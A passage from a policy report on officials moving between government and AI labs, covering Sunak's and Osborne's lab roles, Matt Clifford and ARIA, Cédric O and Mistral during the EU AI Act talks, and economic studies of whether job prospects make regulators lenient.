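| Microsoft, one year from 9 October 2025 | £741,735 | 96 | About £7,700 |
| Goldman Sachs, July to December 2025 | £1,096,544 | 175 | About £6,300 |
| One speech, paid for in May 2026 | £94,246 | 3 | About £31,400 |

By these figures, Anthropic paid Sunak less per hour than an investment bank did. This is some evidence that the labs pay the going rate for a former prime minister rather than a premium for influence over AI policy, though the bank may value influence too.

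The Anthropic figure may understate what the job was worth. Sunak declared 3,547 shares at the company's private valuation when the contract began. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion that month, and it joined the stock market in November 2026 at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Even after dilution from newly issued shares, a stake kept until then would have been worth several times its declared value.

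Sunak declared that the pay from all three advisory jobs would go to charity. The register does not name the recipient, but he told ACOBA that the money from Anthropic and Microsoft would go to the Richmond Project, a numeracy charity he and his wife set up. He also said he would not personally benefit financially from the Microsoft role. The donation removes the most obvious motive for favouring the companies, but not every motive, because founders usually want their charity to do well and the shares give the charity a stake in Anthropic's success.

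Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If a similar limit applies to Sunak, the charity may have to wait for its money, and the amount would depend on how Anthropic's value changes in the meantime.

ACOBA recorded the promised donation but did not rely on it in its reasoning. Its letter described the role as paid but did not mention shares. The public learned the form of payment in January 2026, when Sunak registered it, three months after the job began.

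### George Osborne and Matt Clifford

George Osborne didn't need to seek advice. He left the Treasury in July 2016, so the two-year period in which he had to seek it ended in July 2018, more than seven years before OpenAI hired him to work with governments. He had also left Parliament, so he doesn't have to declare his pay. It seems odd that Osborne faced no conditions on a job dealing with governments, when Sunak faced five despite promising to have no contact with the British government. One defence is that Osborne's inside knowledge was more than nine years old when OpenAI hired him. His duty to protect official secrets never expires.

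Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic in September 2026 raised a different problem, because he had not left his public post. Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. He planned to keep that role while serving as Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America. A government department had reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards. Five days after joining the company, he announced that he would step down from ARIA, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026).

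Clifford said he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, and MPs have asked to see the department's assessments. It is unclear whether the Business Appointment Rules applied to him. They mainly cover what people do after leaving government, so they are poorly suited to someone who wants to hold a public post and a lab job at once. MPs' scrutiny after the appointment became public had more effect than the official review before it.

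### The system since October 2025

Eric Pickles, a former chair of ACOBA, told MPs in June 2025 that the committee was "dead in the water, next to useless, utterly pointless", as Markson (2025) reports in *Revolving-doors shakeup*. The government abolished it four months later. Pat McFadden, the minister who planned the change, complained that applicants waited weeks or months for an answer, which put people off working in government. He also wanted to let people who had taken a job without asking apply late. ACOBA had normally refused these applications, which he argued left rule-breakers free to work without conditions.

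Former ministers now apply to the prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, who was Sir Laurie Magnus when the system began. The most senior civil servants and special advisers apply through their departments to the Civil Service Commission, which also regulates civil service recruitment. ACOBA (2025) set the threshold for civil servants at director general, the second-highest grade. Departments still decide on applications from more junior officials, and the Commission audits those decisions. A former tester at the AI Security Institute who joins an AI lab would therefore probably deal only with their department.

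Magnus soon had a case from Sunak. The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards' *Rishi Sunak* lists advice on a newspaper column and on an unpaid seat on a council advising Ukraine's president about economic renewal. Neither role is likely to raise concerns about AI oversight. The adviser must handle such cases alongside older duties. In May 2026 the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026) described a role with three main parts, including ministers' private interests and advice to the prime minister on ministers' conduct.

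Nick Thomas-Symonds, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that under the new system the prime minister may ask former ministers to repay their severance if they seriously breach the rules. Severance is a quarter of a year's ministerial salary, or roughly £17,000 for a cabinet minister. Microsoft paid Sunak more than that for three hours' work. The sum is too small to deter someone with such offers, although a public request from the prime minister to repay it would be humiliating.

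Isabel Doverty, ACOBA's last chair, welcomed the penalty but wanted consequences for everyone the rules cover, not just ministers. *The end of Acoba* (Markson, 2025) reports her warning that splitting the work between different bodies could lead to unequal treatment. She also thought reorganisation would achieve little unless the government simplified and strengthened the rules. She said departments were slow to supply the information ACOBA needed because busy officials treated it as important but not urgent.

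Her criticism is more useful than Pickles's because it also applies to the replacement. The Commission and the adviser rely on departments for the facts, as ACOBA did. ACOBA also had a heavy workload, with a record of more than 370 cases in 2024–25 after the change of government left over 100 former ministers looking for work. By July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a separate standards body set up the day ACOBA closed, was urging the Cabinet Office to explore further sanctions, as Allott (2026) reports in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*.

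### Michael Potter at UKAI

An early AI case under the new system concerned Michael Potter, who led the digital, data and technology profession across the civil service as Government Chief Digital Officer. He left on 5 November 2024 and later applied for a paid, part-time role on the advisory board of UKAI, a trade association for AI companies. The Civil Service Commission approved the appointment with conditions in February 2026, and he took it up in March.

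The Civil Service Commission used the same reasoning as ACOBA. In its *Advisory Board Member, UKAI Trade Organisation Limited* (2026), it agreed with the Cabinet Office that the job was unlikely to look like a reward, because Potter had never met UKAI or made a decision about it. The Cabinet Office said he had seen no information that UKAI might find valuable, but the Commission thought he had probably seen a good deal that could help a body in the AI sector. It considered that information less current because he had been out of office for more than 14 months. It also worried that his contacts could help UKAI build relationships with government.

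Potter, like Sunak, received five conditions. He could not use privileged information and, until 5 November 2026, could not lobby for UKAI, advise it on government contracts or initiate contact with government on its behalf. The fifth condition barred him from advising on any policy or operational matter in which he had played a material part as chief digital officer, and from work concerning UKAI's partners or clients if he had a material relationship with them in that post. The restriction on partners and clients resembles the bar on clients that ACOBA had left out of Sunak's letters.

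The split that worried Doverty has not so far led to obviously softer treatment of officials, though one case is weak evidence. A fairer test would compare the Commission's letters with the Independent Adviser's for similar jobs.

Potter's role was also closer to lobbying than Sunak's in one respect. UKAI advises the government on AI policy, and Potter said he would help shape its priorities and policy positions. The conditions barred him from meeting a minister to argue UKAI's case, but if a proposed AI rule had nothing to do with his old work, he could help UKAI decide what to say about it and a colleague could take the argument to the minister. The conditions covered less than eight months of the job. Since 5 November 2026, the rules have allowed him to attend such meetings himself, provided he uses no privileged information.

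## The French and EU rules and the Mistral case

France's High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP) can forbid a former minister from taking a job, whereas Britain's ACOBA could only advise against it. In November 2022 the HATVP barred Cédric O, who had been President Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until that May, from joining the board of an IT company. Five months later O co-founded Mistral AI, now Europe's best-known developer of AI models, and he advised it on public affairs while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Critics say he helped turn France against strict rules for models like Mistral's.

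### What HATVP can forbid

A 2013 law requires former ministers to get HATVP's opinion on any paid work they start in a company within three years of leaving office. HATVP first assesses the risk that the job would be a criminal offence. A former minister commits an offence by working for, advising or investing in a company that he supervised, signed contracts with or gave official advice about in the previous three years. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a €200,000 fine. HATVP also considers whether the job could compromise the independence of the minister's old department, and since July 2024 it has had to check for foreign influence.

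HATVP can approve a job, approve it with conditions or reject it, and its opinions are binding. In *n° 488100* (2025), the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected a challenge from a man whom HATVP had barred from becoming a football club's head of security. However, HATVP (2026) reports that only 3% of its 2025 opinions on moves to the private sector were refusals, while 76.7% were approvals with conditions.

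### What HATVP told Cédric O

O left office on 20 May 2022 and planned to open a consultancy. HATVP approved it with conditions in its *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022*. Until 20 May 2025, he could not sell services to the ministries responsible for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs, or approach them on anyone's behalf. He could not approach serving ministers who had been in government with him, or certain former ministerial aides still in public posts, until three years after they stopped working together. He also could not advise or invest in any company he had dealt with as a minister in ways covered by the criminal law.

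HATVP also suggested, but did not require, that he consult it before taking on any digital company as a client or buying a stake in one. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, therefore overstates the ban when it reports that HATVP forbade him to own shares in technology companies.

O could not join the board of Atos, a large French IT group. In 2021 the state had given Atos subsidies for quantum computing, 5G and cloud services. O's office had made proposals and given advice on this funding, according to HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022). HATVP found a substantial risk that he would commit an offence by taking the seat, though it did not accuse him of one.

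Mistral did not raise this problem, because it was founded in April 2023, eleven months after he left office, so he could not have subsidised or supervised it as a minister. HATVP reasoned the same way about his consultancy and again, in its *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024), about an education company he planned that year, though both times it warned that clients or investments could still create a risk. French law thus kept him out of an old company that his ministry had helped, but not out of a new one that stood to gain a great deal from his former colleagues' next decisions. At a 2026 hearing of HATVP's president in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a deputy asked whether the controls suit technology sectors whose regulation is still at an early stage.

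It is less clear whether O should have asked HATVP about Mistral. No HATVP opinion on the company is public, and Catherine Morin-Desailly, a centrist senator, told the Sénat (2023) that he had not declared it. He held his shares through his consultancy, Nopeunteo, so he could argue that Mistral was part of the business HATVP had already approved. But HATVP's approval of the consultancy required him to consult it again about any new professional activity, and co-founding a company looks like more than taking on a client. He did consult HATVP about other posts that autumn, including a board seat at Artefact, a digital consultancy. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-244 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) allowed him to take the seat, with similar limits on contacts.

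HATVP confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on Cédric O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). No outcome is public, and opening a file does not mean that HATVP found he broke the rules.

### His stake in Mistral

Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) lists O among Mistral's advisers and major shareholders at its launch but does not give the size of his stake. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that the shares had "reportedly" earned him €23 million, which is probably an estimate of their value rather than money he had received. Investors valued Mistral at about €2 billion in December 2023, so a €23 million stake would have been a little over 1% of the company. By 2026 the valuation had reached $24 billion, according to Euronext's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in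 funding round*. If O kept his shares, they are probably worth several times the earlier figure, even after dilution by new investors.

O testified under oath in May 2026 to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. The chair introduced him as a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral who had advised the company on public affairs until February 2024, and he did not dispute this (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026)). So he had a personal financial interest in Mistral throughout the last and most contested months of the AI Act negotiations.

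### The fight over general-purpose models

*A law for foundation models* notes that the European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act did not explicitly cover foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. Governments began to discuss general-purpose AI in 2022. In June 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject urgent, the European Parliament voted for binding duties on the developers of foundation models.

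That summer, O said Parliament's text in effect prohibited the emergence of European large language models, according to AI Business' *France*. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 companies warned that the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. In September, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up a committee on generative AI and appointed him to it, along with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and representatives of Meta and Google. HATVP's limits covered approaches he made in his private work, so they probably did not apply to a public committee the government had invited him to join.

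In mid-November, Mensch argued that lawmakers should regulate the uses of AI, not the underlying models. In a statement quoted by Willison (2023), he compared foundation models to the programming language C, which nobody regulates although people can write malware in it. Within days, France, Germany and Italy took a similar position in a joint paper. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that they opposed statutory rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first.

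The negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. It gave neither side what it had asked for.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | Binding duties, including reducing risks to fundamental rights | Codes of conduct | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data, with some exemptions for open models |
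| The most powerful models | No separate tier based on computing power | No extra duties in law | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Fines | Yes | None at first | Yes |

The final Act presumes that a model belongs in the top tier if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote at the time that only OpenAI's GPT-4 met this threshold, which would have left Mistral with the lighter duties. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, argued that lawmakers should have required adversarial testing and built-in safety measures for every foundation model. France, Germany and Italy had asked for no statutory duties, but the Act imposes binding ones backed by fines. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable".

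### The allegation and the replies

Corporate Europe Observatory says that O "played an outsized role" in shaping France's position and that Macron listened to him. Morin-Desailly made a similar charge in the Senate on 20 December 2023 and asked how a former minister with a stake in Mistral could sit on a committee meant to inform public policy. Jean-Noël Barrot, then the digital minister, replied that HATVP was responsible for policing conflicts of interest. He denied that private interests had dictated France's position and said the government had listened to everyone concerned. He did not answer her claim that O had failed to declare Mistral.

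Critics also say that O's statements on regulation changed. In 2022, as a minister, he told a technology conference in New York, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." In 2026, the inquiry's rapporteur, the Green deputy Cyrielle Chatelain, suggested that his position had shifted. O replied that it had not changed at all. He said he had always thought Europe too fearful of innovation, and that the rules he objected to had entered the AI Act only in September 2023, long after he left office.

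His dates are wrong, since Parliament had adopted its rules for foundation models in June 2023 and he had criticised them himself before September. He also told the inquiry that developers must seek authorisation to train models above a certain level of computing power, whereas the Act requires them to notify the Commission and meet extra duties. But his main argument is more consistent than his critics allow, because a person can want strict rules for high-risk uses of AI and still oppose rules for the models. He praised the EU's laws on large online platforms, which he had helped negotiate, and regretted the delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, including products for children. Those rules would cost him money, since his new company sells AI education products to parents.

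Mistral denied lobbying to block AI regulation, according to TechCrunch's *France's Mistral dials up call for EU AI Act to fix rules*. It said it supported safety rules for AI applications but feared that the bureaucracy would disadvantage European start-ups. Its case for a European champion looked weaker in February 2024, when it announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral was pressing for looser rules. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying, which the overlap alone does not prove.

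### What the record proves about cause

O had a paid tie to Mistral, and France argued for what Mistral wanted. Neither the campaign group nor the senator identified a meeting or message in which he persuaded the government to take that position, or any contact with someone he was barred from approaching. The bans may have allowed him to talk to Macron himself, because the French president is not formally a member of the government.

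The French government also had its own reasons to protect Mistral. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, bought into the company in its first two funding rounds and would not disclose the amounts, according to Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI*. eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026) reports that Mensch still had to deny in November 2026 that Mistral was Macron's "personal project". Founders could also reach the president without a former minister's help. Macron invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that the state had announced a policy matching something he had said the week before.

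Germany took the same position as France without O's involvement. The German AI company Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including one with Chancellor Olaf Scholz, and its founder attended a cabinet retreat. In its lobbying papers, the company also argued for regulating uses of AI instead of models. Corporate Europe Observatory mentions no former minister in its account of this access. A government that wants a national AI champion might well reach this position without a former minister's help if a promising company is asking for light rules.

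The comparison does not prove that O had no influence. The three governments had met with industry in October 2023 and wrote their paper together, so France may have influenced the other two. O may also have affected how hard France fought or which arguments it used, even if it would have opposed the rules anyway. Official emails, records of calls and earlier drafts of the French position could help settle this. France's lobbying register would be of limited use. As a deputy pointed out at a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, companies have to declare only the contacts they initiate, so they would not have to declare a dinner to which the president invited them.

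On the public evidence, his role was a serious conflict of interest. The claim that it changed French policy is plausible but unproven. The claim that it changed the final law is weaker, because France did not get the self-regulation it had asked for.

### The EU's own rules

The EU's rules on former officials did not apply to O, because he had never worked for an EU institution. National ministers negotiate EU laws, but only their own countries regulate the jobs they take after leaving office.

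Under Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations, former Commission staff must tell the Commission about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to work they did in their last three years there and could conflict with the Commission's interests, the Commission may forbid it or set conditions. If the Commission does not reply within 30 working days, the former official may take the job. The Commission also normally bars senior officials from lobbying their former colleagues for a year on matters they handled.

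Former commissioners have a separate code of conduct from 2018. For two years after leaving office, or three for a former president, they must give two months' notice before starting new work. If the work relates to their old portfolio, the Commission consults an independent ethics committee before it decides. During the same period, they may not lobby commissioners or staff for a company on matters from that portfolio.

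The European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU bodies, has criticised how the Commission applies the staff rules. In an inquiry that ended in May 2022, Emily O'Reilly, who held the post until 2025, examined 100 of the Commission's decisions on staff moves, only two of which were refusals. Many of the approved jobs may have been harmless, and people probably don't apply for jobs they expect the Commission to forbid. O'Reilly's more serious objection was that the Commission approved jobs on conditions it could not monitor. She wanted it to forbid such jobs for a time, and to make approval depend on the new employer publishing the conditions on its website. Anthropic's promise to the British committee that it would follow internal procedures on Rishi Sunak's role would not have met that standard.

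The Transparency Register covers companies that lobby the EU institutions. Commissioners, their political staff and senior officials are supposed to meet only lobbyists whose organisations have registered, and the Commission publishes lists of these meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory drew on the lists to calculate that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. The lists give the subject of each meeting but little of what people said. In *Meetings with Mistral AI*, Pouré used the EU's access-to-documents law to request the minutes of, and correspondence about, several meetings that commissioners or their staff held with Mistral in 2025, after O's advisory role had ended.

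There is no well-documented public case of someone moving from the Commission or its AI Office to a frontier lab in 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that nobody moved, because the Commission's annual reports on Article 16 list only the senior officials whose cases it assessed for the lobbying ban. A technical specialist who left the AI Office to join a lab would not appear. The AI Office has hired such specialists to evaluate models, and they are the people labs would most like to recruit.

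### The same job in three countries

Suppose a digital minister leaves office and, eleven months later, wants to become a shareholder and public affairs adviser at a new AI company. In France, HATVP could allow it if she agreed not to contact her old ministries or ministerial colleagues for three years. It would probably refuse if her office had advised on subsidies for the company, and she could face prosecution if she joined anyway. In Britain, she would have to seek advice, which would probably come in a public letter telling her not to lobby the government or advise the company about government contracts until two years after she left office. Britain would restrict her work as an adviser more than France would, but ignoring the letter would not be a crime. In the United States, she would need no general permission. She could not lobby her old department for one or two years, depending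 on her rank, but she could usually plan the company's lobbying from her first day while colleagues contacted the department.

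## How such ties can change scrutiny, and what studies of other industries found

Most of the American, British and French rules deal with what people do after they leave government, but a job offer may have its main effect before then. Officials who hope to work for a lab may treat it gently while they are still in office. Former officials may give the lab contacts, information or a more persuasive way to describe a problem. Either can happen without the other, so evidence of one is not evidence of both. For example, a tester who went easy on a lab's model may never speak to the government again after the lab hires her.

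Economists have measured both effects in industries where officials make thousands of recorded decisions. Officials make very few decisions about frontier AI and publish even fewer, so conclusions about AI labs depend heavily on how well findings from other industries apply to them.

### When leniency pays

In money terms, leniency pays an official when:

rise in the chance of a job × extra value of the job > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

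Suppose a government tester must decide whether to pursue a worrying result about a lab's new model. A job at the lab would be worth $500,000 more to her than staying in government, and being exposed for dropping the result would cost her $300,000 in lost earnings and reputation. These figures are invented.

| Situation | Effect of leniency on her chance of a job | Expected gain | Chance of exposure | Expected penalty | Does leniency pay? |
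|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only her team sees the test records | Up 4 points | $20,000 | 5% | $15,000 | Yes |
| The government publishes the results and others repeat the test | Up 4 points | $20,000 | 20% | $60,000 | No |
| The lab wants the most demanding testers | Down 2 points | −$10,000 | 5% | $15,000 | No |

High pay makes the calculation more sensitive to her chance of getting the job. If the lab's shares made the job worth $5 million more than staying, a rise of just over 0.3 percentage points in that chance would outweigh the $15,000 penalty. But she would also have more to lose by looking incompetent to the lab, so high pay strengthens whichever behaviour the lab rewards. The calculation leaves out conscience, which decides the matter for many officials.

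### Why the prospect of a job can make officials stricter

If an AI lab wants to hire demanding testers, officials who might work there have a reason to be demanding. Che (1995) modeled this idea mathematically in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* and concluded that a government can gain from letting its regulators move to industry. What a regulator does to qualify for an industry job can make her better at regulating, and she may regulate more aggressively to show companies her ability.

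deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, explain the choice that officials face in Che's model. They can spend their time in government building technical skill or building connections. If employers pay for skill, officials learn their subject thoroughly and enforcement improves. If employers pay for connections, or reward past favours, officials spend their time networking or go easy on companies. In another version of the model, government work teaches nothing that industry wants, and employers simply look for able people. The best regulators then tend to leave, but the government may still do better with an open door, because everyone works harder to look able.

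Che's argument should apply well to technical staff at a body such as CAISI, the US unit that tests frontier models. A lab that hires a tester probably wants someone who can find dangerous behaviour in a model before release, and testers can best prove that ability by finding such behaviour on the job. The argument is less convincing for people who write policy. The United States has few binding AI rules in which they could become experts, and an employer cannot easily judge the quality of a policy document but can tell whom an official knows.

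Companies value expertise in complicated rules more than expertise in simple ones, and they value knowledge of unpublished rules even more. Policy staff who hope for a job in industry therefore also have a small personal reason to prefer complicated or informal arrangements, even if these help nobody else. There is no evidence that anyone kept the White House's testing framework unpublished for this reason.

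Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, makes a different case for letting regulators move to industry. Regulated firms such as electric utilities may invest too little if they fear that a future regulator will treat them badly after they have spent the money. In Salant's model, where each side responds to the other's past actions, the revolving door can increase investment. This benefit matters less for frontier AI labs, which already invest heavily and whose prices no regulator sets.

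### Patent examiners and their future employers

Testing whether officials go easy on future employers is hard because it requires many similar decisions, the names of the officials who made them and a record of where those officials went next. The US Patent and Trademark Office has all of these. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million patent applications, most of them decided between 2001 and 2015, to the examiners who handled them. They then traced which examiners left to join law firms that file patents for inventors.

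Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The low end of each range comes from the strictest comparison, which accounts for some examiners being generous to everyone and some firms filing better applications. Examiners also couldn't choose easy applications from firms they liked, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist group.

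An innocent explanation remains possible. An examiner might admire a firm's work, approve it for that reason and apply for a job there later. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked for patterns that only job hopes would easily explain, and they found several:

- Examiners who later left also granted about 5 points more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer. Those firms never hired them but might have.
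- Leniency toward future employers averaged 7.4 points in years of weak private job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth.
- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where people often look for work. Examiners who stayed in government did not.

The extra patents also seem to have been weaker, since later patents cited them 21 to 27% less often. Examination normally adds about 65 words of qualification to a patent's broadest claim, which narrows what the owner can stop others from doing. Examiners added 11 to 14 fewer words to their future employers' patents.

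However, patents granted by these examiners received 6 to 9% more citations overall from other inventors than patents granted by their colleagues. They may have been better examiners in general but worse when their own job prospects were involved. If so, both Che and the critics of the revolving door are right about them. Tabakovic and Wollmann say they cannot use their data to weigh the bias against any extra effort examiners made in the hope of a job. They also stress that their results don't imply any explicit deal. An examiner may just want to avoid annoying a potential employer.

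Much of this resembles the testing of AI models. Technical staff make judgements about individual companies, could earn far more in industry, and do work that outsiders rarely see. Patent examiners' supervisors formally approve each decision, but in practice they mostly do so with little scrutiny. However, patent examiners can grant or refuse a legal right, and CAISI cannot. A lenient CAISI tester could only leave out an awkward test or soften the wording of a result. The effect on AI testing is probably in the same direction, but there is no reason to expect it to be the same size.

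Credit ratings may be a closer match, because a rating, like a test report, is an assessment of a company and doesn't permit or forbid anything. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research showing that analysts gave higher ratings to firms they later joined, but only by about a tenth of the normal spread in ratings.

The small number of frontier labs also makes any leniency harder to detect. Patent examiners could favour a few firms while treating hundreds of others normally, so comparing firms revealed the favouritism. A tester who sees every frontier lab as a possible employer might go easy on all of them, and a comparison between labs would then show no difference in treatment.

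### Securities lawyers who left for private practice

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, behaved differently. deHaan and colleagues followed 336 who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By mid-2011, 31% had left for private law firms, many of which defend companies against the SEC.

The lawyers who joined firms with the most SEC defence work had been the toughest, the opposite of what we would expect if they had been currying favour. The researchers counted how often each law firm appeared for the defence in their cases. For each additional appearance by a lawyer's future firm, the damages the SEC collected were 28% higher, the likelihood of criminal proceedings was 6.8% higher and the likelihood that the SEC charged the chief executive personally was 7.4% higher. Charging the chief executive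 is a good sign of toughness because it makes an influential enemy.

More able lawyers may simply win more and also get better offers. deHaan and colleagues tried to control for this using each lawyer's law school, experience and likelihood of leaving, and the result held. But they found weaker enforcement on some measures among lawyers based in Washington who left for specialist firms, and among those whose new firms employed many former SEC staff. Connections should be most useful in these cases, so the exceptions fit the theory that officials adjust their behavior to what future employers want from them.

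The study covers only cases that the SEC had decided to bring. The SEC doesn't reveal which investigations it drops, and an official can help a company much more by dropping an investigation than by settling for lower damages. The researchers looked for indirect evidence in cases with heavy media coverage, which would have been harder for lawyers to drop, and found no difference in outcomes. That result is reassuring, but it doesn't directly test whether officials dropped investigations to help companies.

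This gap makes the result a poor guide to American AI oversight, where there are hardly any enforcement cases. Officials mostly decide whether to run a test, what to ask a lab for and whether to publish the answer, and the SEC study could not measure such decisions. The result may be more relevant to the EU, whose AI Office can investigate providers and recommend fines. Lawyers there could build reputations by winning difficult cases.

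The employers also differ. A law firm that defends companies gets more work when the SEC is tough, because companies that fear enforcement need lawyers, whereas a frontier lab is itself burdened by tough regulation. The lab may still prefer to hire tough regulators, as the law firms did, but it has less reason to be pleased that they were tough.

DeHaan and colleagues acknowledge that averages can also hide individual favours. The Project On Government Oversight had identified several SEC cases in which job prospects probably weakened enforcement. In an agency with hundreds of trial lawyers, a few such cases barely affect the average. CAISI is tiny and oversees a handful of labs, so one case could distort much of what the government knows about a model.

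deHaan and colleagues also checked lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms. With a smaller sample of 195 observations, each pairing one lawyer with one case, they found no systematic difference in how tough these lawyers were. This matters for testing bodies that recruit from the labs. Older evidence on people who enter government from industry is confusing. deHaan and colleagues cite two studies of American broadcasting commissioners as showing that industry experience made them friendlier to industry, while a later paper on federal pay cites the same two studies as showing no such bias. In any case, commissioners' party loyalties are hard to separate from their careers. Nothing here supports a presumption that a former lab researcher will be a lenient tester, though nobody has checked.

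### Officials who keep their pay below a legal limit

Both studies inferred who wanted to leave from who later left. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses federal pay to detect interest in outside jobs among people still in government. For most officials, the one-year cooling-off period applies only if their basic pay reaches a limit, which was $172,400 in 2021. Officials who want to lobby soon after leaving have a reason to keep their pay just below that limit.

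The researchers obtained records of 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021 and found unusual clusters of salaries just below the limit in 33 agencies. They estimate that 49% of staff in these agencies respond to the incentive to stay below it, and that they give up an average of $6,400 a year, or 7.4% of the average salary. For someone close to the 2021 limit, $6,400 would be less than 4% of basic pay, which seems a small amount to give up for a year's freedom to lobby.

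The SEC is a useful check because its staff were exempt from the limit until 2013, and a cluster appeared there only after the exemption ended. Staff who kept their pay below the limit were more likely to leave government, and those who left were more likely to become lobbyists. They had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues until they came close to the limit, so they were probably among the people their agencies most wanted to keep.

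It is easier to show that officials value outside jobs than to show that this makes them lenient. Kalmenovitz and colleagues report that agencies with clusters typically impose 8.9 fewer rules than other agencies, and that their rules require less paperwork. This is weak evidence of leniency, because the agencies also differ in their independence and in the work Congress gives them, and a rule that requires less paperwork may be a better rule.

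Evidence from the SEC is again a better test. When the limit began to apply in 2014, the outside job options of lawyers paid above it became less valuable, and those lawyers then took more enforcement action. If job prospects had been making them tougher, as in Che's argument, the change should have led them to take less.

This seems to contradict the finding that lawyers bound for specialist defence firms were unusually tough, perhaps because the two studies measured different things. One examined how hard lawyers pressed cases that the SEC had already filed, and the other how much enforcement they did. A lawyer could show her skill in a few prominent cases and avoid making enemies by starting fewer. The studies also cover different periods, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, it is worrying for AI, because a testing body could produce a few impressive reports while avoiding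 the most awkward questions.

The exact estimates are unreliable. In a March 2023 draft, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated that 32% of staff responded and gave up 5% of their pay. The figures were 31% and 15% in their July draft, and 49% and 7.4% by October. The clusters appear in all three drafts, so the evidence for them is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of their cost.

In the October version, the same researchers used a model to predict that a two-year ban would reduce leniency by 0.5% and that abolishing the ban would increase it by 1.7%. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a business school's summary of the work, gives almost 3% for abolition. Even the larger figure is small, partly because officials can avoid the ban by keeping their pay down.

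CAISI is unusual among the 33 agencies. The others tend to make rules and bring cases with little supervision from elected officials, whereas the White House has controlled even what CAISI announces. One official's leniency can do less damage in an agency with so little independence. But like the others, CAISI deals with an industry that pays very well and lobbies heavily.

The pay limit also matters less to someone who plans only to advise a lab behind the scenes, so finding no cluster of salaries at CAISI would not show that its staff were uninterested in working for the labs.

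Congressional staff behave in a similar way. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* studied every congressional staffer from 2001 to 2016. It found that after a 2007 law barred staffers earning at least 75% of a member's salary from lobbying their former employers in Congress for a year, staffers' pay clustered below that level. Large AI developers have hired former congressional staff as lobbyists, so this result applies to AI more directly than most. It shows that some staff protect their option to lobby later, but it doesn't show that they write weaker bills.

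The findings on job prospects vary with the agency and the job. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) makes this point about the research as a whole, contrasting studies of different agencies that reached different conclusions. For frontier AI, the most useful distinction is probably between technical staff, who can prove their skill by being strict, and officials valued mainly for their contacts. None of this research covers ministers or senators, so the patent results don't justify suspecting a former prime minister who becomes an adviser.

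### What a contact is worth

Former officials can offer a company both contacts and expertise. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by comparing how much money lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator brought in before and after that senator left office. When the senator leaves, the lobbyist loses a powerful contact but still knows just as much about tax law or Senate procedure.

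Lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The drop was immediate, and LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections* puts it at about $177,000 a year for the average lobbyist, with no recovery even after several years. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found a larger drop when the senator had held powerful committee posts, which fits the idea that clients were paying for access.

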